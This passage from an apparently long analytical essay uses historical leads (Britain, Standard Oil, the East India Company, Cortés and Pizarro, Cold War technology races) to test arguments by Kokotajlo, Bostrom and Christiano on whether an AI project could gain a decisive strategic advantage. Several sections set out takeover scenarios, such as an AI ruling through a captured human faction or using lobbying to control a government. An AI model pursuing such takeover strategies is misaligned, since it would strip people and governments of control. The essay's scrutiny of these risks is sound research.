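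The British record supports part of Yudkowsky's explanation. Britain tried and failed to stop its knowledge from leaking, and its main rivals caught up. But access to knowledge was not enough for every country to catch up. After 1843 anyone could legally buy British machines, and Indian merchants opened cotton mills in Bombay in the 1850s, yet South Asia's share of world manufacturing fell from 8.6% in 1860 to 1.7% in 1900. India was under British rule and couldn't protect its new industries with tariffs as Germany and the United States did. It also had less capital and fewer trained engineers.

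A follower therefore needs to be able to use what leaks. In AI, a rival that obtained the leader's methods would still need compute and skilled staff, and if it had neither, even full publication of those methods might help it very little. A rival with both might catch up faster than Germany did, since software is easier to copy than a steel industry. However, a self-improving AI could advance faster than rivals could absorb what leaked, and Britain's inventors never moved that far ahead of their followers' ability to learn.

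### A second Great Divergence?

The White House paper of January 2026 begins with the "Great Divergence", historian Kenneth Pomeranz's name for the period when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest, and raises the question of whether AI might cause a second one. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President, repeats the comparison. Neither gives figures for Britain's lead or explains how it ended, so the Industrial Revolution serves mostly as an opening illustration.

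The paper does have data on AI, and they point in different directions:

- **Compute.** The United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, a larger share than Britain had of coal or iron. The underlying dataset covers only about 10 to 20% of global capacity, though.
- **Investment.** American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9 billion in China. China's public spending narrows the gap, at an estimated $56 billion in 2025.
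- **Models.** Seven countries had a model among the world's top 200 in late 2025, and the last of them, Israel, was only 11 months behind the United States.
- **Use.** The United States accounted for 19% of visits to ChatGPT. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1%.

On this evidence, the United States led by a wide margin in the resources for building AI but only narrowly in model quality. Britain's lead was long by comparison. An 11-month gap might still matter if AI progress became fast enough, but the paper doesn't estimate how much it would matter.

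Britain's share of world output roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870. Most economic forecasts for AI imply a much smaller rise for the United States, even if no other country gained anything. They put AI's effect on output at between 1% and 45%, usually over about ten years. Goldman Sachs, for example, estimates 7% for the world. If only American output rose by 7%, the American share at market exchange rates would go from 25.5% to 26.8%. With a gain of 45%, it would reach about a third.

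These forecasts assume that AI replaces only some human labor. The paper also cites Hanson's 2001 model, in which machines can do every human task and the economy grows by 45% a year. But the paper largely leaves AGI out of its analysis, which is reasonable given its focus on current data, so it offers little evidence on the kind of AI most likely to cause a second divergence.

The comparison also fits American dominance poorly because the original divergence put a group of industrial countries ahead of the rest of the world, and Britain, which started it, lost first place within that group. A second divergence could leave the United States, China and several American allies far ahead of poorer countries without giving any of them control over the other leading countries.

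## What did Standard Oil's market share give it?

Around 1880 Standard Oil refined about 90% of America's oil, a far larger share than Britain had of the world's coal or iron. This gave it considerable power over the prices of the lamp oil it sold and the crude oil it bought. But its market share gave it no way to refuse a court order, and in 1911 it obeyed one that broke it up.

### Refining, crude and world trade

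Refiners heated crude oil to separate it into products, mainly kerosene, which people burned in lamps. The figures for Standard's share of this business come mostly from testimony and from the company's critics. McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, takes several from the record of the government's lawsuit and warns that historians still had much work to do on them. The journalist Ida Tarbell, in *The History of the Standard Oil Company*, gives output for 1898. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* puts the share in 1911 at less than 70%, and writers usually quote 64% for that year.

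| Year | Standard's share of American refining |
|---|---|
| 1870 | about 10% |
| 1879 | 90–95%, including allied firms |
| 1888 | about 75% |
| 1898 | about 83% (20 of 24 million barrels) |
| 1911 | under 70%, often given as 64% |

The dip in 1888 may partly reflect a difference in counting, since the 1879 figure includes refiners "in harmony" with Standard. For 1898, Tarbell attributes a third of the remaining four million barrels to the Tidewater Company, in which Standard held a large minority stake. Counting Tidewater with Standard brings the combined share to about 89%.

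Some of the highest figures overstate Standard Oil's share. Montague, who wrote an early history of the company, gave it 95% of the country's "oil business" in 1878. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911), the government alleged that by 1882 Standard controlled 90% of producing, shipping, refining and selling oil. But Standard didn't produce any crude until 1889. Its share of American crude production reached 33% in 1898 and fell to 11% by 1906.

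Abroad, Standard had competitors it could not buy out so easily. The Nobel brothers and others had built a large oil industry around Baku, in the Russian Empire, and in 1901 Russia produced more crude than the United States. According to the historian Daniel Yergin, the American share of world kerosene exports fell from 78% in 1888 to 71% in 1891, while Russia's rose from 22% to 29%. Standard's share must have been somewhat lower than the American total, because other American firms exported too.

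Oil was also a small part of the economy. *The American Petroleum Industry* (Williamson, Andreano and Menezes, 1966) estimates that the industry's products sold for about 1.25% of America's net national product in 1879. Refining, the stage Standard dominated, added value equal to only about 0.3% of net national product.

### How Standard won its share

Railroads in the 1870s published freight rates that hardly anyone paid, because shippers bargained for partial refunds, called rebates. Rockefeller's firm began receiving rebates in 1868. Crane (2012), in *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, describes what one railroad, the Lake Shore, got in return. Its executives said that when they mixed oil cars into other trains, a freight car took thirty days to travel from Cleveland to New York and back. If they could count on sixty cars of oil a day, they could run trains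 of only oil cars and cut the trip to ten days, so they would need a third as many cars to carry the same amount of oil. Rockefeller couldn't fill sixty cars alone and had to combine his shipments with those of other Cleveland refiners.

A drawback was more aggressive than a rebate, because the railroad paid Standard on oil that its competitors shipped. Under the South Improvement scheme, which the railroads and a few refiners planned in 1871, a member might get back 50 cents of a $2.00 rate on each barrel it shipped. It would also get 50 cents of the full $2.00 that an outsider paid on each barrel.

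The scheme collapsed in 1872 before any oil was shipped under it, but it seems to have worked as a threat. According to the government, by that year Standard had bought all but three or four of Cleveland's 35 to 40 refineries. The company objected that it had begun some of the purchases before the railroad contract was signed. Crane replies that the parties had settled the terms by late 1871, that rumors were circulating, and that Rockefeller used the deal to persuade owners to sell.

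Freight rates probably mattered more than the size of Standard's plants. Around 1880 a typical Standard refinery could process 4,500 barrels a day and a typical independent about 1,000. Yet Williamson and colleagues find that the independent's manufacturing costs were higher by at most 0.12 to 0.25 cents per gallon of crude. An independent could survive that difference. But a 50-cent rebate on a 42-gallon barrel comes to 1.2 cents a gallon, five to ten times as much, and an independent that didn't get the rebate would have had trouble surviving.

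Economists still disagree about how much of Standard's rebates reflected savings in the railroads' costs. Michael Reksulak and William Shughart think the railroads were simply sharing the savings from large, regular shipments. Crane accepts this for part of the rebates but finds no evidence that the rebates were proportional to the savings. Standard also tried to stop the railroads from giving discounts to its rivals, which it would not have needed to do if its advantage came only from lower costs.

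The drawbacks are harder to defend. The New York Central Railroad paid Standard 18 cents for each barrel of competitors' oil that passed through its warehouses, plus 10% of a freight charge. Standard said the 10% covered its investment in the buildings. But the payment rose with the length of the train journey, which had nothing to do with how long a barrel sat in a warehouse. It also depended on Standard's official rate, so a railroad that secretly gave an independent a discount still owed Standard the same amount. Crane suspects the warehouse fee was partly a disguised tax on competitors.

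Standard used its advantage to acquire 123 refineries, 24 pipeline businesses and 64 marketing firms. It closed at least 75 of the refineries and concentrated production at about 20 sites. The former owners usually received Standard stock, and many continued to run their plants.

Pipelines later took over much of the railroads' work. *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly* (Priest, 2012) describes how Standard expanded from refining into the small pipelines that collected oil from wells, then into the long ones to the East Coast. In 1907 the federal Commissioner of Corporations attributed the owners' profits largely to the company's transportation system, according to the newspaper report *The Oil Trust Violates Law* (1907).

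### Price wars or a railroad cartel?

McGee argued that predatory pricing, the popular explanation for how Standard ruined its competitors, would have been a foolish way to build a monopoly. In that account, Standard sold below cost in one town after another until the local refiners went bankrupt, and covered the losses with profits from elsewhere. If a town buys 100 barrels a day, Standard supplies 75 of them, and every seller loses a dollar a barrel in the price war, Standard loses $75 a day and its competitors together lose $25. The competitors can also close for a while, leaving Standard to supply the whole town at a loss, and reopen when the price goes back up. Even if they go bankrupt, their refineries are still standing and someone else can buy them.

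Buying competitors would be cheaper than driving them out with price cuts, because monopoly profits could begin at once and Standard could share them with the sellers. McGee searched the trial record, more than 11,000 pages of testimony and exhibits, and found few specific allegations that Standard had cut prices to drive out refiners. He also pointed out that price wars can't explain how a company with 10% of the business became powerful enough to fight them.

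Dalton and Esposito (2007), in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, re-examined the same record and disputed McGee's reading of it. McGee's logic also has a gap, because his arithmetic treats each price war separately. If one war frightened ten other refiners into selling their businesses cheaply, it might have paid for itself.

*Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* (Granitz and Klein, 1996) argues that Standard's power came from the railroads. In the 1870s, opening a refinery was fairly easy, but building another railroad to the coast was very hard. The three main lines wanted to keep their rates high, but each could gain by secretly undercutting the others. They needed someone to enforce an agreement on rates, and a refiner that shipped enough oil could do it.

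The South Improvement plan would have given the Pennsylvania Railroad 45% of the oil traffic and the Erie and the New York Central 27.5% each. If the Erie had cheated by offering independents a discount and gained ten cars a day, Standard would have moved ten of its own cars from the Erie to the other two lines, canceling the gain. In return for this enforcement, the railroads charged other refiners more, which made them more willing to sell to Standard and discouraged anyone from starting a new refinery.

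Granitz and Klein conclude that Standard had no independent market power in refining, and that it lost its power over prices whenever the railroad cartel broke down. Priest calls theirs the dominant theory, although he thinks nobody fully understands the company's success. Klein (2012) writes in *The "Hub-and-Spoke" Conspiracy that Created the Standard Oil Monopoly* that nearly everyone now accepts that preferential railroad rates were crucial to Standard's growth in the 1870s.

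The two accounts mostly fit together. McGee explains why Standard would rather buy a competitor than fight it, and Granitz and Klein explain why so many competitors agreed to sell. If Granitz and Klein are right, Standard's 90% share was largely a result of its position in transportation. An analyst who looked only at the share would have missed that Standard had to keep that position to maintain its share.

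It is hard to tell how much power over prices Standard had. The average wholesale price of kerosene in New York fell from 18.1 cents a gallon in 1870–74 to 6.1 cents in 1890–94, then rose to 9.4 cents in 1900–04. Costs were falling for much of this time, so the price might have dropped further with more competition. But Standard had to keep kerosene cheap enough to compete with Russian oil abroad and with gas and electric light in cities.

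### Why the share fell before the break-up

Standard was losing market share for at least a decade before the Supreme Court ruled. In 1901 drillers struck an enormous oil field at Spindletop, on the Texas Gulf Coast, and others opened large fields in California and in Kansas and Oklahoma. American crude production more than tripled between 1899 and 1909. Much of the new oil was far from the pipelines that Standard had spent years acquiring, and new companies such as Gulf and Texaco used it to grow. They could afford refineries, since one of typical size cost about as much as the average American industrial firm had invested. Royal Dutch Shell entered the American market after Congress repealed a tariff on oil in 1909.

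Customers also began to want different products. Sales of petroleum as fuel within the United States rose more than sevenfold between 1899 and 1909, and in 1909 the industry sold more fuel oil than kerosene for the first time. Fuel oil needed almost no treatment after distilling, so decades of experience making good kerosene became less of an advantage. Gasoline was also catching up with kerosene. The Cato Institute says gasoline sales passed kerosene sales in 1910. That can't be true of total volume, because the industry still sold more kerosene in 1914, but it could be true of value, since gasoline cost about twice as much by then.

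Congress also removed some of Standard's advantages by strengthening the law against railroad rebates in 1903 and putting interstate oil pipelines under federal regulation in 1906.

Standard kept growing while its share fell. The country's refining capacity more than doubled between the mid-1890s and 1911, so if Standard's share went from 83% to 64% over that time, its own refining still grew by roughly 70%. The American economy likewise kept growing after 1945 as its share of the world economy fell.

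### What the Supreme Court did

The Sherman Act of 1890 banned combinations "in restraint of trade" and attempts to monopolize. The federal government sued Standard Oil under the act in November 1906. In 1909 a lower court ordered the company dissolved, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that order in May 1911 (Supreme Court Historical Society, *Standard Oil v. United States*, 2025).

The U.S. Supreme Court read the act as banning only unreasonable restraints of trade, an approach lawyers call the rule of reason, and its ruling did not depend on a percentage. The Court inferred that Standard intended to exclude others, based on how it had combined dozens of companies under one owner and how it had treated competitors since the 1870s. Standard argued that it couldn't be a monopoly because it controlled very little crude. The Court answered that control of refined oil also gave power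 over crude, since oil producers had to sell to refiners.

Standard Oil of New Jersey, the parent company, had to distribute its shares in the subsidiaries to its stockholders. The lower court had allowed thirty days for this and barred the companies from interstate trade until they finished. The Supreme Court allowed at least six months and lifted the ban, because stopping so much of the country's oil trade might seriously hurt the public. Standard's size therefore gave it more time and kept it in business, but didn't prevent the breakup.

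The break-up produced 34 companies, which at first had the same owners as before. Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million in 1911 to more than $900 million by the end of 1913, and economists who tested several explanations for this found no support for any of them. One successor, Standard Oil of Indiana, used its independence to go ahead with a plan that headquarters had called foolhardy. The plan was to build a full-scale version of its chemist William Burton's process, which more than doubled the gasoline from a barrel of crude.

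The Cato Institute concludes from this that the Court decided the case wrongly and that new competitors were already weakening the monopoly. That may be right as economics, but for comparing Standard with other powers, it matters more that the government could dissolve the country's most famous monopoly without using force.

The legal process was slow, though. In 1892, Ohio's supreme court ruled against Standard's trust, the arrangement that held its companies together, but Standard reorganized under New Jersey's more permissive law and carried on for another 19 years. If AI progress were very fast, a company that could delay the courts for even a tenth of that time might be in a much stronger position by the final ruling.

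### The Alcoa percentages

American courts later drew a rough connection between market share and monopoly. In a 1945 case against Alcoa, the Aluminum Company of America, Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York wrote that 90% of a market is enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64% is doubtful, and that 33% is certainly not enough.

All of these numbers except the 60% are Alcoa's own market share, measured in different ways. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*, the trial court got 33% by including recycled metal in the market. It also left out the aluminum that Alcoa used in its own products. Adding that aluminum back gave about 64%. Hand also excluded recycled metal and got over 90%, so Alcoa was a monopoly.

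Some arithmetic shows why a larger share gives a company more power over price. Suppose a company cuts its output by a tenth to push the price up. Its competitors can defeat the attempt if they replace the missing supply:

| Company's share | Supply the market loses | How much competitors must grow to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 90% |
| 64% | 6.4% | 18% |
| 33% | 3.3% | 5% |

At a 90% market share, the competitors would have to nearly double their production. At 33%, they might produce enough by running their plants a little longer each day. The calculation leaves out new companies entering the market and customers switching to substitutes, both of which happened to Standard Oil.

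Standard was a monopoly in 1880 and a doubtful case in 1911 under Hand's rule. But the rule only tests whether a company can raise prices without losing its customers. Power over a state is much harder to gain, because a state can tax a company, sue it, take its property and imprison its managers. Standard never came close to having that power, even with 90% of the market.

### A company with an army

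Unlike Standard Oil, the English East India Company came to rule a large territory. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. It competed in Asia with Dutch, French and local merchants, so its share of commerce there never came close to Standard's share of refining. But a 1661 charter allowed it to keep soldiers and make war on non-Christian rulers.

The Company's right to make war wasn't enough while its opponents were strong. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India, and lost. It had to pay a fine and ask the emperor's pardon to get its trading rights back.

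By the 1750s the empire had broken into competing states. In 1757 Robert Clive and about 3,000 of the Company's troops won the Battle of Plassey against the ruler of Bengal, whose army was many times larger. Clive had conspired with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, who held back his troops and took the throne afterward. The Company then won another victory, and in 1765 the emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

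Taxing Bengal changed what kind of organization the East India Company was, because farmers, unlike a trading company's customers, couldn't refuse to pay. The Company used the money to hire more soldiers, mostly Indians, who conquered more land to tax. By 1803 it had about 200,000 troops, roughly twice as many as the British army.

The East India Company conquered much of the Indian subcontinent but still answered to the British government. Its charter, directors and shareholders were all in Britain, where it had no soldiers to protect them. In 1773 it needed a government loan to avoid bankruptcy, and Parliament began to regulate how it governed. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its trade in 1833. In 1858, after a large rebellion in India, the British government took over its territories and army.

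Standard had a much larger market share than the East India Company but far less power over governments. The Company had soldiers, tax revenue to pay them, a home government that allowed it to fight, and divided opponents. An AI company with 90% of its market would be closer to Standard, because its offices and data centers would be in countries whose governments could seize them or cut off their electricity. To resist governments better than Standard did, it would need a way to prevent this. AI might provide one if it could do the work of an army, or if a government depended too heavily on the company's systems to risk shutting them down. Standard benefited from a milder form of this dependence in 1911, when the Supreme Court, worried about interrupting the oil trade, gave it a few extra months to break up.

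## Can a lead in technology matter more than a share?

The East India Company won Bengal with about 3,000 soldiers, and in the sixteenth century even smaller European forces conquered much larger states. These forces had a tiny share of the people and wealth in the regions they attacked, but better weapons and ships. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three of these campaigns to argue that an AI would not need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

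| | Hernán Cortés, Mexico | Francisco Pizarro, Peru | Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1519 | 1532 | 1506 |
| European soldiers | about 500, later about 1,000 | 168, later over 1,000 | usually about 1,000 |
| Opponent | Aztec empire, several million people | Inca empire, larger still | trading states, some with more cannons than he had |
| Outcome | took the capital in 1521 | seized the emperor in 1532; Spain controlled the region by 1572 | held several major ports by 1513 |

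Lakeman (2025) writes in *Conquest of the Incas* that Cortés started with about 400 soldiers and that the Aztec empire had about 6 million people, or about 15,000 for each Spanish soldier.

Kokotajlo counts seven battles that Cortés won against forces 5 to 50 times larger before reaching the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés took the emperor hostage and governed through him until the city rebelled and drove the Spanish out. Pizarro arrived just after the Inca emperor Atahualpa had won a civil war, ambushed him at a meeting and later ruled through puppets. Afonso set out to control the trade of the Indian Ocean and took Goa and Malacca, but his attack on Aden failed in 1513, so merchants could still ship spices up the Red Sea to Egypt. Kokotajlo is therefore too generous in saying that Afonso had completed his plan by that year.

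Kokotajlo credits these victories to somewhat better technology and more experience of conquest. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and training could have taken Mexico. But the technological gap may have been much larger than he thinks. One military historian puts Native American armies thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia, mainly because they lacked old technologies such as horses, pikes and metal axes. If so, the conquests of Mexico and Peru show what a very large lead can do, and only Afonso's campaign is evidence about a small one.

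Kokotajlo also says the conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes, but some of those failures were severe. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto brought about 600 to the same region in 1539. Roughly half of them died, and the expedition conquered nothing lasting. Neither man found a large empire with a single ruler to capture, which may partly explain why they failed.

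### Disease, allies and captured rulers

Readers of the essay objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox probably reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did, killing the emperor and his heir and so setting off the civil war. In Mexico it killed the emperor who had driven the Spanish out. One critic added that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where disease worked against them, until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs.

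Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had seized the capital and lost it again. It also killed Cortés's allies. He argued that even if an epidemic destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, an invader facing odds of 10,000 to one would still face odds of 1,000 to one. The critic answered that a state that loses that many people can no longer organize itself, so its strength falls by much more than 90%. Kokotajlo briefly limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then removed the limit after reading several histories.

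Kokotajlo has the better case on how Cortés won, but a decisive strategic advantage also requires keeping control, and disease probably mattered more for that. Later epidemics killed so many of Spain's allies that the survivors could not easily resist when Spain broke its promises to them. Kokotajlo allowed that this might explain how the Spanish came to dominate the region.

Local allies are a bigger problem for the claim that a tiny force won. At the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army. The two sides were fairly even in number of soldiers. In the discussion under Grace's summary of Bostrom, Kokotajlo answered that an AI could use allies in the same way. A takeover might look like a war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge.

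The emperors also let the Spanish get close enough to seize them, a mistake that better-informed rulers could avoid. The Dutch had warned Japan's government before American warships came in 1853 to force the country to open its ports, and Japan's ruler stayed well away from the visitors. Japan had to sign unfavorable treaties but kept its independence. Governments facing an AI would know these histories, though they might not recognize an AI's version of the same trick.

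### How long have leads lasted?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six military and space technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, with the approximate gap between them:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months |
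| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

Some of these gaps depend on what counts as having the technology. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, before the United States had a working one, but Bostrom lists the United States first. The 36-month gap for the hydrogen bomb presumably ends with the Soviet test of 1955, because the device the Soviets tested in 1953 got most of its energy from fission.

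Bostrom inferred that a typical lead is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second began. If the transition took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. If it took months to a few years, either outcome would be possible.

He also showed how a lead of six months could be enough in a takeoff lasting a year. Suppose a project needs nine months to reach the "crossover", when the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12. The follower starts in month 6 and reaches the crossover in month 15. For the three months in between, the leader has a superintelligence while the follower's system still depends mostly on human researchers to improve it.

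This timetable assumes that the follower does not speed up by copying the leader, but Bostrom noted that spies and published work had helped many of the followers in his table. Pure ideas are easier to keep secret because they need no test sites or launch pads. By the early 1970s, British government cryptographers knew the main methods of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academics published these methods several years later. Britain seems to have gained little from that lead because the government hardly used it.

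### Kokotajlo's conversion into AI time

In Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the starting point is Christiano's expectation that AI progress will be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. People usually take this to mean that no single project will dominate. Kokotajlo argued that there was still at least a 30% chance that one would be able to:

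1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier.
2. A country that got 30 years ahead of everyone else could therefore have conquered them.
3. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 years to 0.3 years (about 3.6 months) is worth as much as 30 years was then.
4. An AI project could build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret, even if the rest of the world makes far more discoveries than it does.

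For the first step, Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo system, which chess players use to compare strength. A player rated $d$ points above another has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

With a 400-point advantage, that is 10/11, or about 91%. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. A critic replied that German tanks sent back to 1910 would soon have run out of fuel, because 1910 industry could not have supplied them. Kokotajlo granted that this might be right. His other evidence was that new warships and aircraft easily beat those of 30 years before, which is true, but rivals usually adopted the new designs quickly. Britain's *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete in 1906, and Germany had a ship of the same type less than three years later.

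The Gulf War of 1991 is an example of a lead this long. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimates in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. Iraq had one of the world's largest armies, but the coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours and lost about 300 people, while Iraq lost tens of thousands. The coalition's members were also far richer, so technology was not their only advantage. Winning a war is also easier than keeping control afterward. In 2001 the Taliban fought largely with weapons left over from a war that had ended in 1989. The United States quickly drove them from power, but they regained it in 2021.

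The first two steps are therefore plausible for battles between armies, but less plausible for ruling the world. They also concern a country that is ahead in everything, not a company that is 30 years ahead in one field. An aircraft maker sent back 30 years, for example, could not build its planes without the alloys and electronics that other firms now supply.

The conversion in the third step is simple division, but it is easy to get wrong. Kokotajlo's scenario equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months is worth 5 to 50 years. The lower end is well short of 30 years.

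### Getting ahead by hoarding

The fourth step rests on a toy model in which each project can use its own secret discoveries plus everything that others publish. Suppose the leading project makes 10 discoveries a month and each of several rivals makes 9, and they all keep them secret. Everyone else makes 200 a month and publishes them. If no two discoveries overlap, after a year they have the following:

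| | Public ideas | Secret ideas | Total it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading project | 2,400 | 120 | 2,520 |
| Each rival | 2,400 | 108 | 2,508 |
| Everyone else | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |

The leader makes less than 5% of the discoveries but can use more ideas than anyone else, and its advantage over each rival grows by one idea a month. So Kokotajlo was right that a project can be ahead without innovating more than the rest of the world.

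But a lead of 12 ideas amounts to less than two days, because each rival gains 209 ideas a month, 9 of its own and 200 public ones. To be 3.6 months ahead after three years, the leader would need to produce about 30 ideas of its own a month. That is still a small part of the world's total, but it is more than three times what any rival produces.

Kokotajlo pointed out that the model leaves out feedback. If a project that knows more also discovers more, the gap widens faster. Christiano thought the model also left out trade. Companies sell access to their private technology and spend the money on more research, so a project that refuses to sell will have less to spend than its competitors and fall behind. Kokotajlo answered that investors had funded unprofitable AI companies for years, and that a government could tax the whole economy to pay for a secret project. A company might also sell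 the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. These replies answer much of the objection, though going without revenue would be more expensive in a fast-growing economy.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo found a mistake in it that his critics had missed. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone's research speeds up, a follower needs less time to find the same number of ideas, so the leader's head start in time shrinks.

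| | Before the speedup | Ten times faster, same secrets | Ten times faster, ten times the secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas a follower gains each year | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leader's extra ideas | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Lead in time | 3 years | 3.6 months | 3 years |
| Equivalent lead at the old pace | 3 years | 3 years | 30 years |

The 2019 argument works only if a lead of a few months or years, which is common in technology, stays the same length while progress speeds up, as in the last column. In the middle column, the leader has the same secrets as before and has gained nothing from the speedup. To keep a three-year lead through a tenfold speedup, it has to accumulate ten times as many secrets.

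Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars speeding up on a highway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. If each project relies entirely on its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the time gap becomes much shorter.

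How long a lead lasts therefore depends on the share of useful research that the leader does itself. Yudkowsky's arithmetic about Engelbart led to a similar conclusion in 2008. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. He gave no calculation for the 30%, but it is far more than the leader's share in the toy model.

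Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough during such a takeoff, and that leads of this length are common at the start. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight the American government. He thought it might instead use AI for lobbying and other political work to take control of the government from within, much as Cortés first ruled through the emperor he had captured.

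### Would weapons arrive as fast as ideas?

Faster research does not by itself speed up factories or armies. Suppose a leader and its follower each need two years to build a drone factory that makes 1,000 drones a month. If the leader starts three years earlier, it can have 36,000 drones before the follower has any. If it starts 3.6 months earlier, it can have only 3,600, even if its research is 100 times faster than research used to be.

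Wars take time too. The coalition spent more than five months moving its forces to the Gulf before it attacked Iraq, so a lead of 3.6 months would have run out before the fighting began. Cortés needed over two years to take Tenochtitlan. To turn such a short lead into power, AI would have to speed up production and transport as well, or the leader would have to win with tools it could use at once. Kokotajlo's examples are of the second kind. They include cyberattacks, propaganda and better software for existing military drones. A short lead in such software could matter a great deal, but the ships and aircraft of the Industrial Revolution are poor evidence of how much.

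### Leaks and coalitions

Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to become only slightly more common as research sped up, because human spies still need time to get hired and win trust. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. He thought Britain had failed to keep its industrial technology to itself because technology leaks more from an entire economy than from a single project.

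A shorter period leaves less time for a leak. If serious leaks occur at random, once every two years on average, a project has a 22% chance of avoiding one for three years and an 86% chance of avoiding one for 3.6 months. But the project also has to keep its secrets while it builds the lead. Kokotajlo imagined that taking about five years, and the chance of avoiding a serious leak for that long is only 8%.

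The two-year figure is invented, and the real rate may be worse. Kokotajlo later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies thought the Chinese government had probably already penetrated those companies. A single theft could also reveal more than it used to, since a copy of a finished AI system contains the results of years of research. But a follower might need months to learn to use what it had stolen, and if progress is fast enough, the leader will have a better system by then.

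Rivals could also pool their secrets. In the toy model, two rivals that share everything have 216 secret ideas after a year and the leader has 120, so they overtake it at once. Kokotajlo thought such coalitions would be hard to form, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that the second- to tenth-strongest countries could usually defeat the strongest if they united, but they rarely do. Christiano expected AI progress to depend more on computing power, energy and data, which companies already buy from each other. If so, the rivals would not need a special alliance, and a leader that kept to itself would be cut off from this trade.

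The Aztecs' neighbors formed a coalition with Cortés because they feared Tenochtitlan more than they feared him. An AI leader might likewise find allies among countries that fear its main rival. It might also choose to share its research. *AI 2040*, a later plan by Kokotajlo and his co-authors that he discussed with Lawfare, proposes that the United States and China be very open with each other about their AI research, so that neither feels it has to race.

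## Could a leader's share grow until it outweighs everyone else?

A leader might not have to fight anyone if its economy could grow larger than all the others combined. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, tentatively concluded in 2025 that the United States or China probably could outgrow the rest of the world after developing AGI, but only by making a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. His analysis did not cover military responses.

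### Growth that speeds up with size

Modern economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. Davidson expects AGI to break this pattern, because a country could then use its output to make more workers. Factories would build chips and robots, which would run more factories. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

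He illustrates the idea with a formula in which larger economies grow faster:

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

$Y_0$ is a country's starting output, $t$ is time in years, and $k$ sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment the growth rate is $k$ times current output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, neither trades with or copies the other, and $k$ is 0.01 a year per unit of output:

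| Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 1.6 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula gives the leader infinite output after 1.67 years, so it applies only until some physical limit slows growth. With a smaller $k$, the same growth would take longer.

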